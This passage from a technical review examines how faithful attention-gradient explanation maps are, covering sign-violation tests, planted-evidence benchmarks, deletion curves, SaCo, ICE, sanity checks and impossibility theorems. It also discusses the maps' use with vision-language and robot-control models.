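One of the three removals also favors the product, because setting an attention weight to zero is exactly the change that the product estimates. The published rates are averages over all three removals, so the size of this advantage is unknown, but it has a limit. If the product made no errors under that removal, its average error rate under the other two would be 1.5 times the published one, or about 0.03 on Yelp, 0.05 on AG News and 0.09 on VQA 2.0. These rates are still far below those of raw attention. For the transformers, the same worst case would be 0.43, though the last layer's product is unlikely to have made no errors under that removal.

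The violation test also covers only the predicted class. The strongest inputs usually support that class, which favors any map that marks every input as supporting. Covert and colleagues' results for wrong classes showed that such a map can do very badly at explaining why the model rejected a class.

A very small change in confidence counts as much as a large one. If a review contains five words of praise, removing one may hardly change the confidence, and the direction of such a small change can be due to chance. This adds errors for every method, even one whose signs are correct, so some of the 29% for the transformers may be noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a weakness of the test, and use the three kinds of removal to reduce the problem. Ignoring changes below some threshold, or reporting violations separately for positive and negative values,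 would have made the results easier to interpret.

### Tests with planted evidence

Another approach is to build a dataset in which researchers know in advance which inputs support a class and which oppose it. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, did this while working on explanations for pathology. A pathology model typically receives thousands of small patches from one tissue slide, with a single label for the whole slide. This is called multiple instance learning, and the set of patches is called a bag. Nobody knows the correct sign for each patch on a real slide, so they planted their evidence in bags of 30 handwritten digits:

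- In 4-Bags, a bag with an 8 belongs to class 1, a bag with a 9 to class 2, a bag with both to class 3, and any other bag to class 0. A 9 therefore opposes class 1 but supports class 3.
- In Pos-Neg, a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more different digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9.
- In Adjacent Pairs, a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A 4 supports class 1 if there is also a 3, and is irrelevant otherwise.

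Hense and colleagues scored each explanation by how well its highest values picked out the supporting digits and its lowest values the opposing ones. The score is the average of two areas under a precision-recall curve, and 1 is perfect. They used a model with one attention layer and a small transformer with two layers, and trained each of them 30 times:

| Method | 4-Bags (one layer / transformer) | Pos-Neg (one layer / transformer) | Adjacent Pairs (one layer / transformer) |
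|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Raw attention / rollout | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| xMIL-LRP | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

xMIL-LRP is their version of relevance propagation, which holds attention constant in the way Ali and colleagues proposed. Gradient times input again does much worse in the transformer, as it did in the violation test. Integrated gradients holds up better here, perhaps because two layers are few. The scores for Adjacent Pairs are harder to interpret, since the models themselves hadn't fully learned that rule. An explanation can disagree with the planted answer there because it correctly describes a mistaken model.

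This test covers every digit in the bag, not just the top one, but it doesn't check whether the scores are positive or negative. A method that gave supporting digits a 3, irrelevant ones a 2 and opposing ones a 1 would get a perfect score, even though it marks every digit as supporting. A clipped map would lose points because it gives irrelevant and opposing digits the same value.

Hense and colleagues didn't test the attention-gradient product. In the model with one attention layer, holding attention constant should give almost the same values as the product if the last step is linear, as in the film review. The product would then probably score close to xMIL-LRP, which scored about 0.9 on the two easier tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to the transformer, where the product's signs are most in doubt.

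In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) reused two of these tasks and reported a separate score for supporting digits. On 4-Bags, ordinary attention scored 86.8 out of 100 for supporting digits but only 53.1 for the average of supporting and opposing digits, so its score for opposing digits alone must have been about 19. Attention found the digits that supported the class well but was very poor at finding those that opposed it, even when the researchers read the map in reverse.

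Chraki and colleagues' own model learns a second attention map during training, which has to stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. Using this second map as the map of opposing evidence raised the average on 4-Bags to 89.7. This shows that the opposing digits can be found, but the method requires training a new model, and Chraki and colleagues didn't compare it with the attention-gradient product either.

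For real slides, Hense and colleagues had to test the explanations by removing patches in order of relevance. xMIL-LRP gave the best ranking for all eight combinations of dataset and model. They also reasoned that the prediction should flip once all the patches that support it are gone. In the transformer, it always flipped when they removed patches in xMIL-LRP's order, but not consistently with the other methods. This roughly checks that the patches marked as supporting did support the prediction, but it doesn't test the patches marked as opposing.

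### Newer models

Repeating the violation test would take little compute, since it needs only one map and a few extra model runs per case. Recent work has mostly tested how maps rank inputs instead. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods on ten pathology datasets and found that attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. They require a good map to separate supporting from opposing evidence, but they scored the maps by removing patches from the top and bottom of the ranking. The six methods did not include the attention-gradient product. Su and Luo used the same kind of test for BiCAM, which keeps the product's signs.

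Liang, Wu and colleagues (*DeltaTrace*, 2026) calculate signed scores for the words in a language model's prompt. They run the model once with the original prompt and once with the words masked, then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the words. On Qwen3-8B, their ranking did better than six other methods in a deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. As with integrated gradients, a correct total doesn't guarantee that any single word has the correct sign. They used only the positive scores when they tested whether the method finds the relevant passages.

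*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski et al., 2026) trains a simple substitute model to imitate a vision transformer's decisions about one class, using groups of similar image regions. Each group has a fixed sign, and the substitute's design guarantees that enlarging a positive group never lowers the substitute's score. The signs are therefore always correct for the substitute, but this doesn't guarantee that the transformer reacts the same way. The main version of the explanation leaves out the negative groups.

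Raw attention, at least, has recently been tested against interventions, in models that detect faked speech (*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, 2026). The correlation between attention and the measured effect of intervening was +0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in the other, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second condition, the model consistently attended to a set of handcrafted cues, although removing them lowered its error rate.

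## How far can the tests of faithfulness be trusted?

Most tests of attention-gradient maps remove inputs in the order the map ranks them and measure how the output changes. Such tests can show that a ranking is better than chance, but a map can get a perfect score while marking an opposing input as supporting. The results also depend on what replaces the removed inputs, because the model may never have seen anything like the altered input in training. Other checks test whether a map changes when the network loses what it learned, but no published check appears to have tracked how the signs of an attention-gradient map change.

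### Deletion and insertion curves

Like Chefer and colleagues' masking test, a deletion test removes the highest-ranked inputs in steps and plots the accuracy or the probability of the predicted class after each step. A small area under the curve indicates a good explanation. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty input and restores the inputs from the highest-ranked down, so a large area is good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed them for images.

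In the film review, the attention-gradient products are +1.00 for "great", +0.02 for "film" and −0.90 for "awful", so the words are removed in that order. If the other attention weights stay as they are, the class score goes from 0.12 to −0.88, −0.90 and finally 0, and the average height of the curve is −0.57. Removing the words in order of raw attention takes out "awful" second, which brings the score back up to 0.02 and gives an average of −0.27. A lower average is better in the deletion test, so the test correctly ranks the products above raw attention.

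But the curve depends only on the order. Adding 1 to all three products gives 2.00, 0.10 and 1.02, which marks "awful" as a supporting word but leaves the order and the score unchanged. Clipping the products also preserves the order. A deletion curve can show that a map ranks an opposing word too high, but not that the map gives the word the wrong sign.

Deletion tests also remove opposing inputs last, when there may be little confidence left to change. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) show this with a picture of a linnet in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. Removing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the order came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or a random map. Confidence hardly changed after that, so the order of the other 70% had almost no effect on the score. Removing the lowest-ranked inputs first, as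 Cui and colleagues did with their zebra, tests opposing inputs more directly. The two removal orders can give very different results. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, integrated gradients came first on three measures that start from the top of the ranking and last on the one that starts from the bottom.

### SaCo

Wu and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which removes one group of pixels at a time and puts it back before removing the next:

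1. Sort the pixels by their attribution, divide them into ten groups of equal size, and add up the attributions in each group.
2. Replace each group separately with the picture's mean value, and record how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher attribution also causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between their attributions to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
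4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a number between −1 and 1.

A random map gets about zero, because it is as likely to be wrong about a pair as right. Wu and colleagues found that the older measures often didn't separate random maps from real ones, and sometimes ranked a random map above Transformer Attribution or AttCAT. These are SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers:

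| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |

With ten groups, multiplying the last layer's attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. This is good evidence that the gradient improves attention maps. GAE's lead is less certain, because AttCAT, which keeps negative values, scores almost as high when the groups are small.

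SaCo uses the size of the attributions as well as their order, but its score doesn't depend on where zero lies either. Adding a constant to every pixel's attribution raises all the groups equally, so the differences between them stay the same. If each word of the film review is its own group, the signed products, the clipped products and the products with 1 added all get a perfect score of 1, while raw attention gets 0.67. SaCo also doesn't directly penalize clipping for hiding the difference between irrelevant and opposing inputs, because two groups that both have a value of zero add nothing to either sum.

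SaCo is one of three measures used in Šula's (2026) master's thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. The thesis extends the principle behind GAE (which Šula calls TransMM) from attention weights to learned features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each patch's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Šula multiplies the strength of each feature in a patch by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then uses the combined result to strengthen or weaken the patch's attention before GAE carries relevance through the layers.

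On chest X-rays, endoscopy pictures and natural images, this improved SaCo by 10.5% to 34.8% over GAE. Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the summed attributions of random sets of patches with the effect of removing them, improved by 9.7% to 43.0%. Pixel Flipping, a deletion test, improved by only 1.8% to 10.8%. No measure got worse on any dataset, and neither the features nor their gradients were enough alone. However, all three measures depend on how the output changes when a picture is altered, so they could share the same errors.

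### Inputs the model never saw

A picture with a tenth of its pixels replaced by a flat color, or a text full of mask tokens, may be unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to using such inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights. An older objection is that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the model lost information or because the input was strange. They find this too weak, since for a given trained model the replacement did cause the fall.

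Their example is a model that judges the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose the model gives "pleasant" a probability of 0.8 for "positive". If the mask token happens to get 0.5, masking the word lowers the probability, so the word counts as supporting. If another training run produces a model that gives the mask token 0.9, "pleasant" counts as opposing, although both models learned the same thing about the word. A removal test can therefore mark a correct sign as wrong, which is a problem for both the violation test and the curves.

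Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how well BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, then classified the texts. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the words or replaced them with mask tokens. Replacing the words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens, and cutting them out lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with another model's guesses often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

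The better remedy was to change the training. Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each text with at least half of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. It also changed the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 52 points but the retrained models' by only 36. With both kinds of model, LIME still beat integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main comparison, so comparisons between methods may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

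Getting a good score also doesn't require much insight into the model. Hase and colleagues tested a search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. They didn't test attention-gradient maps.

Covert and colleagues later addressed the problem with their fine-tuned classifier. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed another method, F-Fidelity, which adapts a trained model to altered inputs and tests the explanations on the adapted copy. As Basu and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *ICE*, this requires access to the weights and separate fine-tuning for each dataset. The adapted copy may also use its inputs differently from the original model.

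### ICE

Basu and Chakraborty's method, ICE, compares each explanation with random ones that undergo the same treatment, and leaves the model unchanged. In one of their examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 for "positive". It gives 0.72 to the two highest-ranked words alone and 0.50 to an empty text. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the effect. If they do better than 46 of 50 random pairs of words, the explanation has a win rate of 92%.

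ICE then repeats the test, replacing the other words with stretches of text from other examples instead of deleting them. It first excludes words that would give away the answer. In the same example, the win rate drops to 44%, slightly worse than chance.

Basu and Chakraborty applied both versions to attention and gradients in seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for attention in Llama 3.2 was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement text. The win rate for gradients hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%), so which explanation seemed more faithful depended on the version used. On long film reviews, replacement text usually gave the higher win rate. For attention in Llama 3.2, the rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement text. Neither version is neutral, since deletion leaves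 broken text and the inserted words may carry sentiment. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting a result more when they agree.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". That label is too strong for most of them, because only two were below 40% and several were within two points of chance.

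Basu and Chakraborty compared their results with human judgment for three models on e-SNLI. The correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as reasons was below 0.04 in absolute value. Noise in both measures would push the correlation towards zero, and one dataset isn't enough to show that win rate and overlap are unrelated everywhere. But the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning not to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. ICE doesn't test signs either, because it keeps the highest-ranked words and never checks whether a word marked as opposing lowers the score. Basu and Chakraborty also tested attention and gradients separately but didn't test their product.

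### Maps of untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks that don't require removing parts of the input. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes in either case can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every step of the backward pass, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

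With random weights in the upper layers, maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and a rank correlation that ignored signs still showed a resemblance to the original maps. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Because the outline came from the input and only the signs depended on the trained network, anyone who looked only at the bright areas would have missed the change.

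The attention-gradient product could behave the same way, and clipping could make the problem worse. Suppose many heads have the film review's attention weights, but random upper layers make each gradient +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average signed product for each word is then close to zero, but the average clipped products are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the attention weights. A clipped map could therefore look sensible even if the network above the attention had learned nothing.

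Two papers from 2026 have put related maps through the first check. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that GAE's maps do respond to changes in a vision transformer's weights, but cautions that this doesn't make them faithful. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, tested a gradient-weighted version of rollout on a small vision transformer for medical images, and first compared it with other methods in removal tests:

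| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.470 |
| Rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.304 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.188 |
| Masking each patch separately | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.602 |
| Random map | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.005 |

The gradient-weighted rollout did best on both curves. But after Angelakis replaced all the weights with random ones, its maps had a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the originals, so Angelakis advises caution about its good scores. This similarity is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because two maps can rank their patches in opposite orders and still have a cosine similarity close to 1. Maps with the values (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The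 ranking of the patches did deteriorate in Angelakis's test, though the test covered only 28 pictures.

According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result of a sanity check depends on the task, and guided backpropagation passes if the pictures contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail even though it responds to the weights.

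*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's internal values correlated with sentiment, and a simple classifier could predict sentiment from them better than chance. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on randomized copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

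The paper doesn't test attention-gradient maps, and the comparison needs some care when applied to them. In the one-head classifier, the products are the exact contributions of the words whether the values are trained or random. A map of a random network can therefore be faithful to that network, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about praise and criticism.

### The impossibility theorems

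Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some signed methods can't reliably tell us whether the output rises or falls when an input increases slightly, even though their signs seem to show this. A loan applicant might want to know, for example, whether a higher income would help. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

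Completeness ties the attribution to a baseline that may be far from the input, while the question is how the score changes near the input. The score s = a − 1.2a² from the earlier curvature example equals 0.2 at a = 0.5, and so does the score s = 0.4a. Both are 0 at the baseline a = 0, so any complete method gives a an attribution of +0.2 in both cases. But a small increase in a from 0.5 lowers the first score and raises the second, and the attribution doesn't distinguish between them.

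Bilodeau and colleagues show that two models can have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. This holds for any attribution and any two kinds of local behavior, provided that the class of possible models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. No rule for interpreting the attributions can then guarantee better results than random guessing across the whole class. Plain gradients don't have this problem if the change to the input is small enough.

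This is a worst case, and a trained network isn't an arbitrary member of its class. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases on average. In experiments with networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images, where each input was a single pixel.

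A positive integrated gradient therefore does not guarantee that more of the same input would raise the score. With a single input, a complete attribution gives the exact effect of removing it, as long as removal means returning it to the baseline. With several inputs, completeness does not guarantee this for each one.

The theorem doesn't apply to attention-gradient maps, because they aren't complete in a deep network. Clipping breaks completeness even in the film review, where the clipped products sum to 1.02 and the score is 0.12. The products also depend on how a network divides the computation among its parts, while the theorem assumes that the attribution depends only on the model's outputs. But Hao and colleagues' integrated version is complete for the attention weights of one layer, so the theorem could apply to questions about changing those weights if the layers above are flexible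 enough.

The theorem doesn't cover attention-gradient maps, but that doesn't make their signs more reliable, since the gradient still describes only tiny changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) identifies another obstacle. Even in very simple functions, one value per input can't correctly describe a group of correlated inputs, although one value for the whole group can. This matters for words that can stand in for each other.

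Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. This can take many runs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output of a fairly smooth model. Checking the sign of one word takes far fewer, with one extra run for each way of replacing the word.

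## Do such maps show how a large language model reasons?

At best, an attention-gradient map of a language model shows which parts of the input raised or lowered the score of an output word. It can't show an intermediate inference that never appears in the text, because it covers only the input. Three of the four recent versions for generative models also clip negative values, so they don't show whether a part raised or lowered the score. To study intermediate steps, researchers use other tools that break the network's internal vectors into recognizable features.

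### From one class score to a sequence of words

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. An explanation therefore needs a target for each token of the answer, usually the logit of the token that the model wrote. One input can support some words of an answer and oppose others, and explaining the sum of the logits can make these effects cancel. Explaining each token separately avoids this, but takes 300 backward passes for an answer of 300 tokens.

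The model's earlier output also becomes part of its input. Suppose someone asks which currency people use in Kyoto, and the model answers "Kyoto is in Japan, so they use yen". A map for "yen" may give most of the credit to "Japan", a word the model wrote itself. The gradient treats "Japan" as given, because no gradient passes through the choice of a word. It measures how the question affects "yen" if the earlier words of the answer stay the same. If the model wrote the whole answer again without "Kyoto" in the question, it might name another country, and the effect on "yen" would be much larger.

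Attention-gradient methods need the attention weights and their gradients, but fast attention programs, such as FlashAttention, calculate the weights in small blocks and keep only the weighted sums of the values. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head has a table of 100 million weights, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 200 gigabytes to store them at two bytes per weight, and as much again for the gradients. Researchers usually switch to slower code that stores the tables, which limits them to short inputs or small models.

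Storing them isn't strictly necessary. GAE needs only one row of its final matrix, the row for the position that predicts the word. Call this row r. It starts with a 1 at that position and zeros elsewhere, and a program can update it from the last layer down to the first:

r ← r + r·Ā_l

Each entry of Ā_l depends only on the queries, keys, values and the gradient of the head's output, so the program can compute Ā_l one block at a time and discard each block after using it. This saves memory but requires recomputing the attention weights.

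### Four recent versions

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, adapted the method to vision-language models that answer in whole sentences:

1. For each token of the answer, run a backward pass from its logit and calculate the clipped product (∇A ⊙ A)⁺ in every head.
2. Average the heads, giving more weight to heads that put their attention where the gradient is positive.
3. Weight each layer by the size of its gradients and by its depth, then carry the relevance through the layers much as GAE does.
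4. Combine the maps of all the tokens, giving more weight to tokens that depend strongly on the prompt and that the model wrote with high confidence.

The depth weights matter most. Shen compared the maps with human attention maps for the same questions, scoring how far each map's values at the places people attended to were above that map's average. The score was 1.014 for the full method and −0.210 without depth weights, almost the same as for GAE over all layers (−0.205). The weights grow exponentially with depth. They are a softmax of the layer number times 0.2, Shen's setting, which gives the last 20 of the model's 64 layers about 98% of the weight. Although the method includes every layer, its map mostly describes what late layers take from positions where earlier layers had already mixed the information.

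*GRAF-VLA*, from November 2026, applies the same clipping and weighting to a robot control model. A vision-language model reads the camera images and the instruction, and a decoder then turns random noise into 50 planned actions over 32 steps. The model doesn't output a word to explain, so the method instead explains the sum of the squares of the decoder's outputs over all steps, which needs only one backward pass.

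With this target, an input gets a positive value if it makes the outputs larger, whether or not it favors the action the robot chose. Suppose one output would be 2 but is 0.5 because an obstacle is in view. The obstacle lowers the square from 4 to 0.25, so its product should be negative. Clipping removes negative products, so the map would omit the obstacle even though it held the robot back.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) used a layer-wise attention-gradient method to study how models count objects in pictures. They clipped the gradient at zero, multiplied it by the attention weight and averaged over heads. They then added the identity matrix, divided each row by its sum and multiplied together the resulting matrices from the last few layers.

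The formula printed by Sengupta and colleagues uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the chosen word becomes less likely. A positive gradient therefore marks attention that works against the word. In the film review, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.56, and the gradients of the loss are −1.76 for "great", +2.64 for "awful" and −0.09 for "film". Clipping removes the negative values, so the map for "positive" would highlight only "awful". Sengupta and colleagues describe positive gradients as useful for the prediction, so their program may include a minus sign that the formula lacks, and the sign is worth checking before reusing the formula.

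The exception to clipping is the version Huang, Guo and colleagues used in *Through Their Eyes* (April 2026) to compare a model's attention with people's gaze. They call it AttnLRP, but the formula is the plain product A⊙∇A, without AttnLRP's special rules for the softmax and multiplication. They divide each row by its sum, average over heads and add up the layers, giving later layers more weight.

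Dividing a row by a negative sum reverses all its signs, as in the film review, although Huang and colleagues call the division "sign-preserving". The small constant they add to the divisor prevents division by zero but not this reversal. Averaging over heads can then mix rows with correct signs and rows with reversed signs. The signs are also lost by the end, because Huang and colleagues compare the map with the share of time a person spent looking at each item, which can't be negative.

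| Version | Target | Clipping | Combining layers | Test of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | Logit of each token | Product | Multiplies, mostly late layers | Removing image patches |
| GRAF-VLA | Sum of squared decoder outputs | Product | Multiplies in the language model, adds in the decoder | Removing image patches |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Loss for selected tokens | Gradient | Multiplies the last few | Overlap with objects |
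| Huang and colleagues | Score based on the answer's logits | None | Adds | Human gaze and clicks |

### What happened when researchers removed parts of the image

Shen tested GLIMPSE on a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. One test deleted the highest-ranked patches, and the other restored them to a blurred image. Both measured how likely the model still found its original answer, on a scale adjusted for the blurred and the complete image. These are the areas under the curve for the top 5%, 15% and 30% of patches:

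| Map | Restoring (higher is better) | Deleting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.081 / 0.115 / 0.249 | 0.904 / 0.813 / 0.723 |
| GAE, all layers | 0.078 / 0.120 / 0.194 | 0.979 / 0.943 / 0.896 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | −0.005 / 0.170 / 0.321 | 0.937 / 0.802 / 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.134 / 0.276 / 0.424 | 0.855 / 0.718 / 0.617 |
| Human attention | 0.149 / 0.344 / 0.502 | 0.852 / 0.707 / 0.589 |

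GAE over all layers, which had done well on small vision transformers in 2021, did worse than raw attention in five of the six columns. GLIMPSE fixes most of that. But the human attention maps, which contain no information about the model, beat GLIMPSE in every column. Shen uses them as a stand-in for an ideal explanation. A more cautious reading is that people look where the answer is, and a competent model needs the same region, so a map can do well on this test just by locating the relevant object. The test shows that GLIMPSE ranks patches usefully, which is much weaker than showing that it reveals how the model reached its answer.

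For robots, it makes a difference whether earlier output stays fixed. *GRAF-VLA* describes one test in which the robot follows its normal path while the program checks how much a masked image would change the next planned actions. In the other test, the robot carries out the actions planned from the masked image, so errors can build up. The main rival was AGVP, which averages raw attention over early layers. The results of the second test are success rates in percent:

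| Test | Random patches | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% masked (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% masked (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept (higher is better) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |

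GRAF-VLA did clearly better on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks, but worse on LIBERO when only a few patches were masked or kept. In the test with a fixed path, raw attention (AGVP) did slightly better even on Meta-World at most masking levels. With the top 40% masked, the planned actions changed by 19.0 for AGVP and 18.1 for GRAF-VLA. So on Meta-World, AGVP's map was generally slightly better for predicting the next action, while GRAF-VLA's was better for predicting whether the robot would succeed. The comparison also favors GRAF-VLA somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for each benchmark with the same kind of success test (on other random seeds) and left AGVP at its published settings.

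Removal tests have a further problem with models that combine text and images. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) point out in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that such models can often answer a question about a picture from the text alone. Removing image patches may then not change the output, even if the model used them. *GridVQA-X* (June 2026) similarly argues that current tests lack the known answers needed to tell real reasoning across text and image from shortcuts.

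One remedy is to choose test cases more carefully. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (May 2026) keeps only questions where editing the expert-marked region shows that it caused the model's prediction. This gives a known location to compare a map with, but not the correct sign for every other region. Such care is fairly new. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention was the most common basis for explaining models with several kinds of input, and that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

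### Three meanings of "reflects the model's reasoning"

Saying that a map shows how a large language model reasons can mean that it shows which inputs mattered, whether each one raised or lowered the output, or what intermediate steps the model took. These claims need different evidence but are easily confused in papers.

The removal tests above help assess whether a map identifies the important inputs. An ideal attention-gradient map could do this, but a clipped one would show only the inputs that support the output.

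An ideal signed map could also show whether each input raised or lowered the score of a chosen word. A clipped map can't, because clipping sets opposing evidence to zero, and this can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one of Shen's examples, a model was asked who uses a restroom and answered that it was for both men and women. The map highlighted the sinks but not the urinal, and Shen concluded that the model had given the urinal too little weight. But a urinal should count against "unisex", so the map would show the same dark patch whether the urinal had no effect on the score or had lowered it and been outweighed by the sinks. The model's answer mentions "urinals and sinks", so it hadn't simply overlooked them.

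Even an ideal map couldn't show the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Suppose two models complete "The currency used in Kyoto is" with "yen". One first works out that Kyoto is in Japan and then recalls Japan's currency, while the other has memorized that Kyoto goes with yen. If removing "Kyoto" lowers the score of "yen" by 4 in both models, the correct value for "Kyoto" is +4 in both. The other words can also have equal values, in which case the two correct maps are identical. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to replace the internal representation of Japan with that of Britain and see whether the answer changes to "pound".

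Attention-gradient methods also produce a table for every layer, and these tables contain more information than the final map. They can show that the last position received helpful information from the position of "Kyoto" in layer 20, but not whether that information was "Kyoto", "Japan" or something else. They also have no entries for the feed-forward networks, where a model may do much of the computation that maps a city to its country.

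Shen goes further in an example where a model lists the foods on a table. The foods in the foreground come first and get the highest scores. Shen calls this clear evidence that the method uncovers the model's internal stages of visual reasoning, but the order of the foods is already visible in the answer. The map adds a region for each word, which could help someone check the answer but doesn't show stages of reasoning.

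The counting study shows the same limit. In a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, the average relative error on patterned backgrounds rose from 0.137 for fewer than ten objects to 0.533 for 40 to 50. Yet more detailed prompts changed the maps in much the same way whether the pictures had few objects or many. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a model can attend to the objects and still fail to count them, but the maps do not show what went wrong in the counting.

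They also tried to improve counting by changing the attention weights. In late layers, doubling attention to the objects and halving it for the background raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on their artificial pictures from 0.33 to 0.35. The same change in the middle layers lowered it to 0.10. More attention to the relevant patches can evidently make the answer worse, depending on what the layer does with them.

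### Tools that trace the steps

Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) are meant to show such steps. Researchers replace the model's feed-forward networks with a trained substitute that represents each internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. A feature is a direction in the vector space that ideally stands for one recognizable thing, such as Japan. The graph links the features active for a particular prompt, with a positive or negative weight on each link. In the example above, a graph could contain a link from "Kyoto" to a Japan feature and another from that feature to "yen". The memorizing model's graph would have no such intermediate step.

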